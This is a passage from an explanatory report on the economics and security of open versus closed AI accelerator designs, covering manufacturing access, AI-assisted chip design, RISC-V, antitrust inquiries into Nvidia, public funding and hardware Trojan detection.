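A lower fixed cost also reduces the number of chips a company must sell to break even, which is F/(p − c) at a price of p. If it charges $20,000 a chip, well below the reported B200 price of $30,000 to $40,000, it must sell about 36,800 chips with a closed design or 29,400 with an open one. The open design would help a start-up that expects to sell 30,000 chips, but it makes little difference to one that expects to sell 5,000 or 200,000.

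Design cost is probably not what keeps most rivals out of Nvidia's market. A newcomer that made 100,000 chips from a closed design would spend $11,400 on each, far below Nvidia's price. It would also have to pay for sales, servers and networking, but Nvidia pays for these too and still earns a high margin.

Getting the chips made is a bigger problem. Components for 100,000 chips would cost $640 million, more than the design itself, and the HBM alone would cost $290 million. According to Somala, the four largest designers spent $52 billion on components in 2025, so the newcomer's order would be only about 1% the size of theirs. Memory makers and packaging firms that have sold out have little reason to prioritize such a small customer. If the newcomer had to pay 35% more than Nvidia for HBM, it would lose the entire $1,000 per chip that the open design had saved.

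### The open route to manufacture

Designers can avoid many of these costs by using an old process. Edwards recounts in *Google/SkyWater and the Promise of the Open PDK* that foundries kept their design kits secret for more than twenty years. Then Google paid for the US foundry SkyWater to publish the kit for its 130-nanometre process. GlobalFoundries followed in 2022 with a 180-nanometre kit, according to Google (2022), and the German research institute IHP has also published a kit. In October 2025, the foundry ICsprout released a 55-nanometre kit, which ECOS Team's *ICsprout 55nm Open Source PDK Officially Released!* (2025) called the most advanced open kit ready for manufacture at the time.

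These processes are too old for data-centre accelerators. Google's first TPU, in use since 2015, already used a finer, 28-nanometre process. But old processes are much cheaper. *Improving Chip Design Enablement for Universities in Europe* (2025) puts the cost of a production-ready chip at about $5 million on a 130-nanometre process, less than a hundredth of the 2-nanometre figure. Conti and colleagues think that open kits and open design software could reduce development costs tenfold. That could make many specialised low-power chips affordable, but it wouldn't make a rival to the B200 affordable.

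Open design software works on these processes, though not as well as commercial software. *Using Open Source EDA Tools in ASICs for HEP* (2025) describes a test in which engineers used both kinds of software to design the same three circuits with IHP's kit. The open tools produced working digital designs at 50 MHz. The commercial tools needed less manual work and produced smaller circuits that used less power. The engineers compared design files, not finished chips.

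Open design tools may become competitive before open process design kits do. PULP's researchers have designed a 130-nanometre chip with no proprietary tools, and in late 2025 they were using open tools on a 22-nanometre process. But *Toward Open-Source Chiplets for HPC and AI* points out that only the foundry can open an advanced kit. *Reproducibility in open-source RISC-V HW flows* (2026) still lists design tools and the work of fitting circuits to competitive kits among the main bottlenecks.

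Small designers reduce the fixed cost further by sharing production runs, in which dozens of designs go on one set of masks and each designer pays for only part of it. The first run that Google sponsored on SkyWater's process had 40 slots, all free to designers, according to RISC-V International. Tiny Tapeout's *Wafer.space* reports that a newer service, wafer.space, charges $7,000 for 1,000 chips on GlobalFoundries' 180-nanometre process. Most of the chips arrive as bare silicon. Tiny Tapeout divides a single slot into tiles and has sold them for about €50 each.

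The weakness of this route became clear in early 2025, when Efabless, which organised the shared runs at SkyWater, shut down after a funding round unexpectedly fell through. One of Tiny Tapeout's chips was waiting for packaging and another was still in the factory, according to Tiny Tapeout's *Efabless shuts down*. Tiny Tapeout (2025) calculated that it would need about 50 times as much volume to get the old price again. The low prices had relied on subsidies and on one company gathering enough orders.

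Tiny Tapeout moved most of the stranded digital designs to IHP's process within months, which would have been much harder if their owners had only had finished layouts for SkyWater. New services also appeared, and Tiny Tapeout sent 12 chips to three factories in 2025, according to its *2025 Year in Review*. But some of the new terms were worse. IHP only lent out its chips, for up to two years and only within the EU and Switzerland. ChipFoundry, founded by two people from Efabless, goes ahead with a run only if customers fill at least half the slots, Tiny Tapeout says. An open kit protects designers from losing their work when an intermediary fails, but they still need someone to collect orders and pay the foundry.

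### AI is making design cheaper

AI tools also reduce the fixed cost of both open and closed designs. The best-documented case is Jalapeño, OpenAI's chip for running models. OpenAI (2026) reports that the chip took nine months from initial design to tape-out and believes that no advanced, high-performance custom chip has been developed faster.

The nine-month figure probably excludes some early work. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, count about 16 months from the first hiring, in mid-2024, to tape-out in November 2025. Early in 2025, about nine months before tape-out, the press was already reporting that OpenAI would finalise a design within a few months (summarised in OODA Loop's *OpenAI set to finalize first custom chip design this year*). Even 16 months is very fast. Roach (2026), in *‘This is how AI should be used’*, writes that OpenAI halved the typical development time.

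It is hard to tell how much of this was due to AI. OpenAI says that its models helped engineers explore designs and change, measure and verify circuits faster. The models also made the matrix engine 10% smaller and the vector units 8% smaller. Shan and colleagues accept that AI sped up the work, but also credit heavy spending, pragmatic decisions and a very strong team. Broadcom, which has decades of experience, turned the design into a physical chip.

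Smaller circuits save little money directly. Shrinking all of the B200's processor silicon by 10% would save at most about $90 a chip. OpenAI instead used the space freed by smaller circuits to add computing power.

Software savings could be larger, because software is the biggest item in the IBS estimate. OpenAI's *Jalapeño's first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) describes running a small set of open-weight models on the chip, including three that were not in the original plan. The team used its coding agent to get those three running at high performance within two months. For selected parts of one model, AI-written kernels ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as those written by human experts. The chip did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt as Nvidia's Blackwell systems. Shan and colleagues checked runs in OpenAI's lab, but they consider Nvidia's newer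 Rubin chips a fairer comparison, and Jalapeño and Rubin were about equal in output per dollar.

Cheaper design helps open projects. One person with AI agents can now produce a working accelerator, as openTPU shows, and volunteers can maintain designs that would once have needed a paid team. Lower fixed costs also make smaller production runs worthwhile.

But cheaper design also makes an open design less valuable to a company. If AI cuts F from $500 million to $250 million, the same 20% saving is worth $50 million, or $500 a chip at 100,000 chips. A company that can produce its own circuits quickly has less reason to borrow someone else's or to accept a design that its competitors can also use. AI doesn't shorten the three to four months that wafers spend in the factory or increase the supply of HBM.

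So far, large companies with closed designs have benefited most. Jalapeño uses one of TSMC's 3-nanometre processes and carries 216 GB of the latest HBM, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026*. A small company could not easily obtain either. OpenAI has no plans to offer the chip to others, Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) reports, and Anthropic confirmed in August 2026 that it was looking to start designing its own chips. OpenAI argues that faster design can lower the cost of computing across the industry, but small firms would need access to design tools as good as OpenAI's to benefit. Start-ups such as Cognichip are trying to sell such tools. Cognichip claims that its program reduces months of design work to days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cognichip reveals how its new AI-assisted program can slash chip design times*. If these tools prove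 reliable and cheap, access to manufacturing would matter even more than it does now.

### Did RISC-V weaken Arm?

RISC-V is the closest precedent for an open alternative to an established chip-design supplier. Arm licenses its instruction set for a fee, usually together with a finished processor core, whereas several companies sell RISC-V cores.

The open RISC-V instruction set has clearly changed what chip companies use for internal controllers. Nvidia, for example, designs its own RISC-V cores and pays no outside supplier for them. Customers who want to buy a core can choose among suppliers including Andes, Tenstorrent and MIPS. MIPS used to sell processors with its own instruction set but has since rebuilt its business around RISC-V.

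Wasson (2026) argues in *For Automakers, RISC-V Isn't Just About Ownership* that RISC-V suits carmakers. A vehicle platform can stay in production for more than ten years, and the carmaker has to maintain its software for even longer. If that software runs on RISC-V, the carmaker can change core suppliers without starting over, and being able to leave gives it leverage in negotiations. Wasson is the chief executive of MIPS and so has an interest in persuading carmakers, but the argument is sound as long as they avoid instructions that only one supplier supports.

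RISC-V has made much less progress in fast general-purpose processors. In September 2025, about 15 years after Berkeley researchers began work on RISC-V, a Tenstorrent engineer said at a company event that RISC-V cores existed for most uses "except high performance – until now". The host computers that control OpenAI's new chips use AMD processors, which run the decades-old x86 instruction set. Arm remains one of the largest suppliers of licensed cores.

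The effect on prices is harder to see, because Arm negotiates licences privately. A customer could win a discount by threatening to switch to RISC-V and then stay with Arm, and the discount would not show up in market shares.

RISC-V spread fastest where the chip's maker also wrote all the software, as Nvidia does for its controllers, so customers had nothing to port. A free instruction set has not been enough to make customers switch where they run their own programs, as they do on phones, servers and data-centre accelerators.

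## What are competition authorities and public funders doing?

By early December 2026, no competition authority had issued a final ruling that Nvidia abused its position in AI chips. The US Department of Justice and the French competition authority were still investigating, and China's market regulator had reached a preliminary finding against the company. Governments were also paying for RISC-V chip projects and spending far more on factories. Most of these measures could help a rival sell its chips, but few would help a small company get an open design manufactured.

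### A large share is not an offence

US law lets a company have a monopoly but bans it from gaining or keeping one by unfair means. Since 1966, courts have required proof that the company has monopoly power and that it did not gain that power merely through a better product, good business judgement or luck. EU and French law allow a company to be dominant but not to abuse its dominance, for instance by paying customers to avoid its rivals. If a large market share were itself an offence, a successful company would have a reason to stop improving its products.

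Nvidia has a good case that it earned its lead. It released CUDA in 2007, five years before researchers showed how well GPUs could train neural networks. It later paid about $7 billion for Mellanox, an Israeli maker of networking equipment. *Nvidia's Investment Boom*, a critical study by the Dutch non-profit SOMO, reports that networking brought Nvidia more than $31 billion in its 2026 financial year. Nvidia says it competes on the merits of its technology.

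A company that earned its lead can still break the law in defending it, though the same conduct may have an innocent explanation. According to Kirkwood (2025), in *Nvidia is Building a Shield of Concentrated Power*, Nvidia has acknowledged giving scarce chips to the customers it thinks will use them soonest. That is a sensible way to ration chips, but it also lets Nvidia reward loyal customers.

### The inquiries into Nvidia

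| Authority | Conduct in question | Legal theory | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Department of Justice | Pressure on buyers, acquisitions and stakes | Unlawful monopoly, harmful mergers | Investigation open |
| European Commission | Possible abuses in the GPU market | Abuse of dominance | Preliminary review, 2023–24 |
| French competition authority | Dependence on CUDA, stakes in cloud firms | Abuse of dominance | Investigation nearly finished in July 2026 |
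| China's market regulator | Breaches of the terms on which it approved the Mellanox purchase | Breach of merger conditions and competition law | Preliminary finding in September 2025 |

**United States.** According to Kirkwood, Justice Department officials were concerned that Nvidia penalises buyers who also use other companies' chips. They also asked whether Nvidia offers better prices and earlier delivery to customers who buy only from it or who buy its complete systems. To win a case on these grounds, the department would have to show that the terms shut rivals out of enough of the market to harm competition.

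The department is also asking about Nvidia's $12.9 billion purchase of the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Stan (2026) writes in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* that officials want to know whether Nvidia could use the site to hurt rivals. Nvidia could, for example, make models on the site easier to run on its own GPUs than on other chips. It has promised to keep the platform open and expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027.

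Investigators raided Nvidia's French offices in September 2023. The following year, France's competition authority published a study of generative AI that warned about dependence on CUDA and about Nvidia's investments in cloud companies such as CoreWeave. Kirkwood says the study found that Nvidia was probably abusing its dominance, while BTW Media's *nvidia set to face french antitrust charges* describes it as a warning about the risk of abuse. The second account is more plausible because a market study does not decide whether a company broke the law.

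Dependence on CUDA is not in itself an offence, so the authority would have to identify something Nvidia does to exploit or deepen it. One candidate is Nvidia's licence, which in 2024 barred developers from reverse-engineering the output of its CUDA tools to run it on other companies' chips. The authority has not published its allegations, so it is unclear whether they include this term.

In July 2026 the French competition authority's chief investigator said its inquiry into Nvidia was almost over. According to GDN Online, the investigators must then either close the case or issue a statement of objections. Nvidia could contest the statement in writing and at a hearing, and a separate panel would then rule on it. This stage often takes a year or more, according to The Next Web's *France’s antitrust probe into Nvidia is nearing its end, regulator says* (2026). Stan's report in late October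 still described the inquiry as open.

The maximum fine in France is 10% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. Nvidia's revenue was about $216 billion in the year to January 2026, so the limit would be around $22 billion. The authority can also order changes in conduct or accept binding promises from Nvidia instead of fining it.

**European Union.** The European Commission began collecting views informally in 2023. In mid-2024, people familiar with the matter told reporters that it was unlikely to expand its review while France was investigating. The Commission has had more influence over Nvidia's acquisitions. In 2021 it opened an in-depth investigation into Nvidia's $40 billion bid for Arm, a supplier on which many other chip designers depend, and the US Federal Trade Commission sued to block the deal. Nvidia abandoned the bid in February 2022.

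The Chinese case concerns Nvidia's past commitments as well as its market dominance. When China's regulator approved Nvidia's purchase of Mellanox in 2020, it required Nvidia to keep supplying Chinese customers on fair and equal terms and to keep its products compatible with rival hardware. The US government later banned the sale of Nvidia's most powerful chips to China. Nvidia says the regulator's preliminary findings concern its compliance with those export controls. If so, Nvidia could not have fully met China's supply condition without breaking US law, and other countries can learn little from the case about how Nvidia treats its customers.

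China appears not to have dropped its investigation of Nvidia, although Kirkwood wrote in December 2025 that it had done so after a trade agreement with the United States. Stan (2026), in *US lawmaker says Nvidia kept tech abroad to win China's Mellanox approval*, reports that the regulator has yet to publish its final conclusions and that the 2020 conditions still bind Nvidia. The lawmaker in the title, John Moolenaar, says that Nvidia agreed to keep some critical technology outside the United States to win approval, but he did not name the technology.

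Other authorities have shown interest but have not brought a case. Britain's competition authority identified more than 90 partnerships and investments linking Nvidia and five other large technology companies, but had taken no formal action by the end of 2025. On 4 December 2026 the French authorities hosted a G7 meeting on competition in key AI inputs, according to Autorité de la concurrence's *G7 French Presidency hosts Competition Summit regarding key inputs into Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

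Kirkwood argues that governments may go easy on Nvidia because their own AI plans depend on its chips. Some evidence from the United States supports this. When asked about Hugging Face, the Justice Department said it would keep prioritising the advancement of "Super Intelligence", the White House's term for AI. But the department has opened new lines of inquiry since Kirkwood wrote, including one into Nvidia's deal with the chip designer Groq.

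### Stakes, licences and hired staff

Merger rules mainly cover deals that give one company control of another. EU rules usually don't cover a small stake without special voting rights. US rules cover some smaller purchases, but exempt stakes of up to 10% that the buyer holds purely as an investment. Hiring a rival's engineers is ordinary recruitment, and a non-exclusive licence leaves the seller free to license the same technology to others.

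Nvidia has used all these methods. SOMO found that Nvidia took part in 283 funding rounds involving 241 companies between 2021 and 2025. In about 250 of those rounds, investors received only shares. Nvidia put $5 billion into Intel for a stake of roughly 4% and $2 billion into the design-software company Synopsys. The Financial Times estimated in May 2026 that Nvidia had committed about $90 billion to investments and partnerships in 16 months.

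A stake of 4% barely changes Nvidia's incentive to compete with Intel. If Nvidia lost a sale to Intel and Intel made $5,000 on it, Nvidia's share of that profit would be $200. The influence and access to information that a stake could give Nvidia are more serious concerns, especially at Synopsys, because Nvidia's rivals, including designers of open accelerators, depend on Synopsys's software. Competition authorities do review some of these deals. The US Federal Trade Commission cleared the Intel investment in December 2025, before Nvidia completed it.

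Nvidia also invests in its customers. In 2025 it announced plans to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, which agreed to buy Nvidia systems, though Nvidia reportedly cut the sum to $30 billion in March 2026. LeMagIT's *La menace d’un procès antitrust pèserait sur Nvidia* (2026) reports that similar financing for smaller cloud companies could expose Nvidia to an antitrust suit. AMD gives its customers financial incentives too, but a start-up selling an open accelerator could not afford to do so.

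The Groq deal comes closest to a purchase. Groq designs chips for running models, and its founder, Jonathan Ross, had worked on Google's first TPU. In December 2025 Nvidia took a non-exclusive licence to Groq's technology and hired Ross and several other executives. Press reports put the price at $20 billion. SOMO found that Nvidia recorded the deal at about $17 billion, around two and a half times Groq's last valuation.

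About $14 billion of that was goodwill, the amount by which a price exceeds the value of the separately identifiable assets. Under US accounting rules, a company records new goodwill only when it has acquired a business, so Nvidia's accounts suggest that it got much more than a licence. Competition law, however, applies a different test.

The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal to avoid a merger review (Stanciuc, 2026, *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal*). The department would have to argue that the deal worked as a merger even though Groq still exists and can license its technology to others. Stanciuc thinks this may be hard to prove, because the test in antitrust law is generally whether control has changed hands. The department could seek fines, but it is unlikely to make Nvidia undo the deal.

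An open design would only partly protect against deals of this kind. If Groq had published its RTL under an open licence, other companies could have continued to develop the chip whatever Nvidia did. But the engineers who understood it best would still have gone to Nvidia, and they were probably worth more to the company than the existing circuits.

### Which remedies would help an open-design entrant?

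Competition authorities could order several changes if they found that Nvidia had broken the law. The ratings in this table are judgements about a small company selling an open accelerator.

| Remedy | What it acts on | Help to the company |
|---|---|---|
| Sell software and hardware separately | Software | Small |
| Allow CUDA programs to run on other chips | Software | Large, if it has a good compiler |
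| Make NVLink and networking work with rival chips | Data-centre equipment | Moderate |
| Ban exclusive terms and loyalty discounts | Sales contracts | Large |
| Limit advance reservations of HBM and packaging | Manufacture | Large |

Offering CUDA separately from Nvidia's GPUs would not help customers, because it is already free to download and runs only on those GPUs. Removing the limits on translating CUDA programs would help more, but AMD would benefit first because it already sells chips and has tools for converting CUDA code.

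The public conditions in China's decision on Nvidia's Mellanox deal cover interoperability, bundling, supply and open-source software, according to EconoTimes' *SAMR Lists Two of Seven Conditions as Confidential in Nvidia’s Mellanox Deal*. A similar interoperability duty elsewhere could let a data centre keep its Nvidia network and add another company's accelerators. An authority would need engineers to enforce it, because Nvidia could formally comply while rival chips ran slowly on its equipment.

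Limits on loyalty discounts matter most to companies that can supply only a few chips. Suppose a customer needs 10,000 accelerators. Nvidia charges $30,000 for each, but takes 10% off the whole order if the customer buys nothing from anyone else. A customer who buys n chips from a newcomer loses a discount worth $30 million in total, so the newcomer's price can be at most

$30,000 − $30 million/n

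| Chips the newcomer can supply | Highest price it can charge |
|---|---|
| 5,000 | $24,000 |
| 2,000 | $15,000 |
| 1,000 | $0 |

A newcomer with only 1,000 chips to sell would have to give them away. The savings from an open design could not offset such a discount. These figures are hypothetical, and no authority has yet proved that Nvidia offers such terms.

Cases about loyalty discounts are slow and hard to win. The European Commission fined Intel €1.06 billion in 2009, partly over rebates to computer makers. EU courts annulled the fine because the Commission had not properly shown that the rebates could shut out an equally efficient rival, and the final judgment came in 2024. If a case against Nvidia also took 15 years, a ruling would come many chip generations too late to help today's start-ups.

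A company with a finished design might benefit most from a limit on how much HBM and packaging capacity the largest buyers can reserve. None of the four inquiries appears to focus on this. A strict limit could also prolong the shortage, because suppliers use large advance orders to pay for new production lines.

### Public money for open chips

Antitrust cases can remove obstacles for a new company, but they don't pay for its chip. Jackson and Hogg suggest that competition authorities advocate public investment in open-source technologies and public computing resources to help smaller companies overcome their larger rivals' advantages of scale. They also want authorities to advise governments on how industrial policy affects competition.

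The largest European project of this kind is DARE (Digital Autonomy with RISC-V in Europe), which began in March 2025. The Barcelona Supercomputing Center leads its 38 partners, and the first three-year phase has a budget of €240 million. DARE aims to develop three chiplets for supercomputers and AI, along with their software. Codasip is developing the general-purpose processor, Openchip the vector accelerator and Axelera AI the AI accelerator.

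DARE's budget is little more than a third of IBS's estimate of the cost of developing one 2-nanometre chip, but the companies also bring their own technology. DARE may produce few open designs because using RISC-V does not oblige the companies to publish the RTL for that technology. A European supercomputer centre could therefore gain a local supplier but still be unable to have another company make the chip.

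An earlier EU-funded programme, the European Processor Initiative, taped out a RISC-V test accelerator in 2021 on a 22-nanometre process from GlobalFoundries, a US company with a plant in Dresden. SiPearl, the French company that grew out of the initiative, taped out a much larger and more advanced processor, Rhea1, in 2025. Rhea1 uses closed cores licensed from Arm and a 6-nanometre process from the Taiwanese foundry TSMC.

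Other governments have paid for different parts of the work:

- The US defence research agency DARPA launched two programmes in 2018, worth about $100 million, for open circuit blocks and automated design software. One result was OpenROAD, a free program that turns RTL into a layout.
- India has funded SHAKTI, a family of RISC-V processors from the Indian Institute of Technology Madras with published RTL. Intel made one test chip on a 22-nanometre process, and a state-owned Indian plant made another at 180 nanometres.
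- A research centre backed by the Japanese government chose Tenstorrent in 2024 to help design an AI accelerator for Rapidus, a new Japanese foundry. The plan links a design to a factory from the start, but Tenstorrent licenses its cores for a fee.

OpenROAD has probably done the most for open designs, because anyone can use it on any chip for which they have a suitable process design kit, whereas a grant for one processor mainly helps the people who want that processor.

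Governments spend much more on factories than on projects like DARE. Germany is contributing up to €5 billion, about 20 times DARE's first budget, to a plant that TSMC is building in Dresden with three European companies. The United States awarded TSMC up to $6.6 billion for its plants in Arizona. These subsidies spread production across more countries, but they also strengthen TSMC, which already makes nearly all AI accelerators.

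Conditions on subsidies can limit that effect. The European Commission approved the German subsidy on the condition that the Dresden plant accept outside customers and help small companies gain access. But the plant's most advanced process will be in the 12- to 16-nanometre range, which is suitable for a research chip like Occamy but several generations behind the processes that Nvidia and Google use.

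Public purchases can also deepen dependence on Nvidia. JUPITER, a European supercomputer in Germany, contains about 24,000 Nvidia chips. The EU's supercomputing body, which also supports DARE, paid half of JUPITER's €500 million cost, an amount roughly equal to DARE's whole budget. Every researcher who writes CUDA code for the machine makes it harder to leave Nvidia later. SOMO argues that public funding should reduce such dependence instead of locking it in. A funder could help reduce it at little expense by requiring publicly funded software to run on at least two vendors' chips, which would give a future open accelerator some programs to run.

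## Is an open chip design more secure?

An open design makes flaws easier to find, but it can't show that a finished chip is free of them. Researchers who test open processors regularly find mistakes that the developers missed. But a factory can add a malicious circuit without changing the published RTL, and the most reliable way to check a chip against its design is slow and destroys the chip. No company sells a data-centre accelerator with a fully open design, so most of the evidence comes from ordinary processors and small security circuits.

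### OpenTitan and Caliptra

Supporters of open designs argue that outsiders can look for flaws, that buyers need not rely on the vendor's claims, and that companies can share security circuits instead of each designing their own. Two open roots of trust offer a test of these arguments. A root of trust is a small circuit that checks a device's firmware at startup and holds the keys that the device's other security checks depend on. Someone who controls it can make a compromised machine appear healthy.

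In 2009, Google began shipping devices with other companies' roots of trust. By 2014 it had decided it needed its own design for stronger assurance, according to Google's *Fabrication begins for production OpenTitan silicon* (2025). It later helped start OpenTitan, an open root of trust that the non-profit lowRISC maintains. Nuvoton, a Taiwanese chip company, makes the first version. According to Google's *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026), Chromebooks with this chip were on sale by March 2026, and Google expected to use it in its data centres later that year.

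A customer can read OpenTitan's design code (RTL) before buying the chip and may have another company make it. The chip's owner can also take control of firmware updates and no longer need the vendor's approval for each one. The OpenTitan project has more than 300 contributors and 446,000 lines of design and test code. Its engineers run over 40,000 tests a night, and Google reports that the tests exercise more than 90% of the code. This is thorough by industry standards, but a test can exercise a line of code without detecting an error in it.

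Caliptra is a block for start-up checks that companies build into their own data-centre processors, GPUs and storage drives. Microsoft founded the project with AMD, Google and Nvidia in 2022. According to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* (2025), anyone may contribute to it or use it, but the four founders settle major technical questions by a three-quarters vote. Axiado, which makes security chips for servers, offers it as an option. Competitors can share the block because few customers choose a GPU for its start-up checks. They all benefit when someone improves it, though a mistake in the shared design can also harm them all.

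In 2023 Microsoft hired the security firm NCC Group to review an early version of Caliptra's firmware. NCC Group's *Public Report* (2023) lists 26 vulnerabilities, all of which Caliptra's developers fixed before publication. Two consultants did the testing in 30 person-days. NCC Group found a new problem while checking the fixes.

The review is good evidence that Caliptra needed outside reviewers, but weaker evidence that open designs are more secure, because Microsoft paid for the experts and could have hired them to examine a closed design. Because Caliptra is open, its other users could read the findings and check the fixes themselves.

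Later reviews didn't catch everything either. OSV's *Caliptra Update-Reset Secure-Boot Bypass* (2026), an entry in a public database of flaws, describes a problem in the start-up code of Caliptra 2.1. An attacker who already controlled another part of the chip could get altered firmware past Caliptra's check while Caliptra kept reporting the approved version. Manufacturers build this code permanently into the silicon, so they can't replace it in existing chips. CHIPS Alliance released the RTL for version 2.1 only in October 2025, so probably few finished chips contained the flaw.

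### Who reads published code?

Academic researchers concentrate on open processors because they can get the source code. *WhisperFuzz* (2024), for example, presents a tool that looks for circuits whose timing leaks secrets. It evaluates the tool on three open RISC-V cores, explaining that the source code of most commercial processors is unavailable. Most recent tools of this kind are tested on the same three cores.

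*GoldenFuzz* (2025) reports five vulnerabilities in open cores and two in a commercial one, the BA51-H. The developers confirmed that they hadn't known about them. Researchers test open cores far more often, so we can't tell from these numbers which kind of core is safer. But well-known open designs get free testing from outsiders that most closed designs never receive.

Little of this attention reaches small projects. A researcher who wants to publish a new testing tool will choose a core that other researchers know, not one person's accelerator on GitHub. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) recommends open security designs but notes that such projects typically have limited resources, and suggests that governments and philanthropists fund more of them.

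Attackers can also read published RTL, which saves them from working out a chip's logic from the physical circuit and lets them rehearse an attack in simulation. *ZTEE*, an essay by Flashbots, a cryptocurrency research company that favours open hardware, concedes that secrecy slows attackers down. It adds that Common Criteria, the main international scheme for certifying secure chips, rewards developers for keeping their designs confidential.

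Publishing a design is riskier for hardware than for software. When someone finds a flaw in an open-source program, its developers can usually send every user a corrected version. A chip's owner may have to turn off part of the chip or live with the flaw, while attackers can read exactly how the chip works. Keeping the design secret protects a chip only temporarily, though, because a determined attacker can buy one and study it.

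### GhostWrite

Publishing only part of a chip's design can do little for security, as the GhostWrite flaw shows. Researchers at CISPA, a German security institute, found this serious flaw in the C910 and C920 processors from T-Head, Alibaba's chip subsidiary. It let any program write to any part of a computer's memory and so take over the whole machine.

*RISCover* (Thomas, García Arribas and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that finds processor flaws by comparing chips' results rather than by reading code. Two processors that follow the same instruction set should give the same result for the same instructions, so the program sends short random sequences of instructions to several vendors' chips and flags any chip that disagrees with the majority. In tests on eight processors, it found the GhostWrite vulnerability within a second.

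T-Head had published RTL for the C910, but reviewing it would not have revealed GhostWrite because the faulty circuit was in the vector unit, which T-Head had left out. A vector unit applies one operation to many numbers at once, and T-Head omitted it because the RISC-V standard for such units wasn't final.

The researchers also found a previously unreported flaw in T-Head's C906 that lets an ordinary program freeze the chip. This one was in the published code, and they could reproduce it in simulation. They then ran Cascade, one of the fastest tools for testing RTL, on both published designs for 14 days. Cascade missed the C906 flaw because it never generates the unusual instructions involved.

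Testing real chips was also faster. Thomas and colleagues' program ran up to 59,000 instructions a second on a processor core, while Cascade ran 26 a second in a simulation of the C910.

Michely (2024), in *GhostWrite vulnerability breaks integrity of T-Head RISC-V CPU*, reports that the researchers told T-Head about the flaws in February 2024, six months before making them public. In April they also warned Scaleway, a cloud company that had just begun using the C910. The only remedy for GhostWrite was to turn off the vector unit, which Linux now does automatically, and the C906 had no workable remedy. Intel and AMD can correct some processor flaws by updating the chip's internal code, but T-Head's chips have no such mechanism.

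Published RTL would have helped more if T-Head had released the version it manufactured and someone had tested it thoroughly. A buyer of an open accelerator should therefore ask whether the vendor built the chip from the published files.

### A suspected backdoor in a public standard

Dual_EC_DRBG is a method of generating the random numbers that encryption depends on. NIST, the US standards agency, published it in 2006 with help from the National Security Agency (NSA). The method uses two fixed constants, and the standard didn't say how they were chosen. In 2007, two Microsoft researchers showed that whoever chose the constants could have kept a secret number linking them. An eavesdropper with that number and a small sample of the output could predict later output.

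Nobody could prove from the standard that such a number existed, because the text didn't include it and no known computer could calculate it from the constants. NIST withdrew the method in 2014, after leaked documents strengthened the suspicion that the NSA had planted a backdoor.

Publishing the method did some good, since outsiders gave a clear warning within about a year. But it remained an official standard for seven more years, and some companies used it in their products. Readers of an open design may notice a suspicious choice without being able to tell whether it is malicious.

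Aarne and Petrie study flexHEG, a proposed open, tamper-resistant add-on that would let a chip's owner prove how the chip is used. They suggest that countries that don't trust each other design such hardware together and justify every choice as they make it. An unexplained constant would then stand out before it became part of the design. They expect physical defences, such as tamper-resistant casings, to be harder to vet than logic because the science is less mature.

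### From published code to a finished chip

A hardware Trojan is a hidden, malicious change to a chip's circuits. The published RTL is only the starting point for making a chip, and someone can insert a Trojan at any later stage.

| Stage | Possible interference | Would reading the RTL reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| RTL | A hidden function in the code | Possibly |
| Layout | A swapped or added logic cell | No |
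| Manufacture | Altered masks or a change to the silicon itself | No |
| Loading of secret keys | A stolen copy of the key | No |
| Packaging and delivery | A substitute chip or an extra component | No |

Up to ten parties may handle a chip during packaging, testing and delivery, according to Flashbots. Key theft is especially hard to detect because it leaves no mark on the chip. Designers can reduce this risk by having each chip generate its own key.

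A hardware Trojan can require only a tiny change to a chip's layout. In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) altered layouts of Ibex, the open RISC-V core that OpenTitan uses. On a 28-nanometre process, they had to swap only two logic cells to make the processor treat every program as fully trusted. The RTL and the wiring between cells stayed the same. They never manufactured the altered design.

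To find such a change, an inspector has to compare the chip with its layout, which foundries' confidentiality terms usually keep secret. For this reason, OpenTitan doesn't publish its layout. Flashbots suggests that a foundry could let a few trusted inspectors make the comparison, or use cryptography to prove that a secret layout matches a public design. But the foundry would choose the inspectors, and the proof would take an enormous amount of computation.

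### Comparing a chip with its layout

Inspectors with a layout can choose among several methods.

| Method | Does the chip survive? | Cost | At the newest processes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electron microscope | No | Equipment costs hundreds of thousands of dollars | Slower and probably less reliable |
| X-ray imaging | Yes | The sharpest images need a particle accelerator | Sharp, but impractical for many chips |
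| Infrared imaging | Yes | Low | Too blurred to show single cells |
| Electrical tests | Yes | Low | Still work, but miss dormant Trojans |

The best public test of electron microscopy is Puschner, Moos and colleagues' *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023), which used four chips, each made on a finer process than the last. One team made ten changes per chip, adding four logic cells and replacing six, and the other team had to find them without knowing where they were. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* (2023) explains that the first team changed the design files because it couldn't alter the finished chips. The second team's task was the same either way, since it was looking for any mismatch between a chip and its design files.

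The team ground and etched away the back of each chip to expose the lowest layer, then took several thousand pictures of it. Software cropped each cell from the pictures and compared it with others that had the same label in the layout.

| Process | Cells | Added cells found | Replaced cells found | False alarms | Imaging time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 | 34 hours |
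| 65 nm | 571,060 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 | 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 15 | 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 360 | 36 hours |

The team found 37 of the 40 changes among 3.4 million cells, with 517 false alarms, few enough for a person to check by hand. All three misses were on the 28-nanometre chip, where one speck of dust could hide a whole row of cells. The researchers hoped that cleaner rooms and better microscopes and software would prevent such misses.

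Dorschel and colleagues reanalysed the same pictures and found that better images would solve only part of the problem. They combined up to 50 pictures of each type of cell to remove noise, then compared the positions of the vias (small vertical connections). This way, they found all 40 changes. But the first team had picked its replacement cells at random, and a skilled attacker would pick ones that look like the originals.

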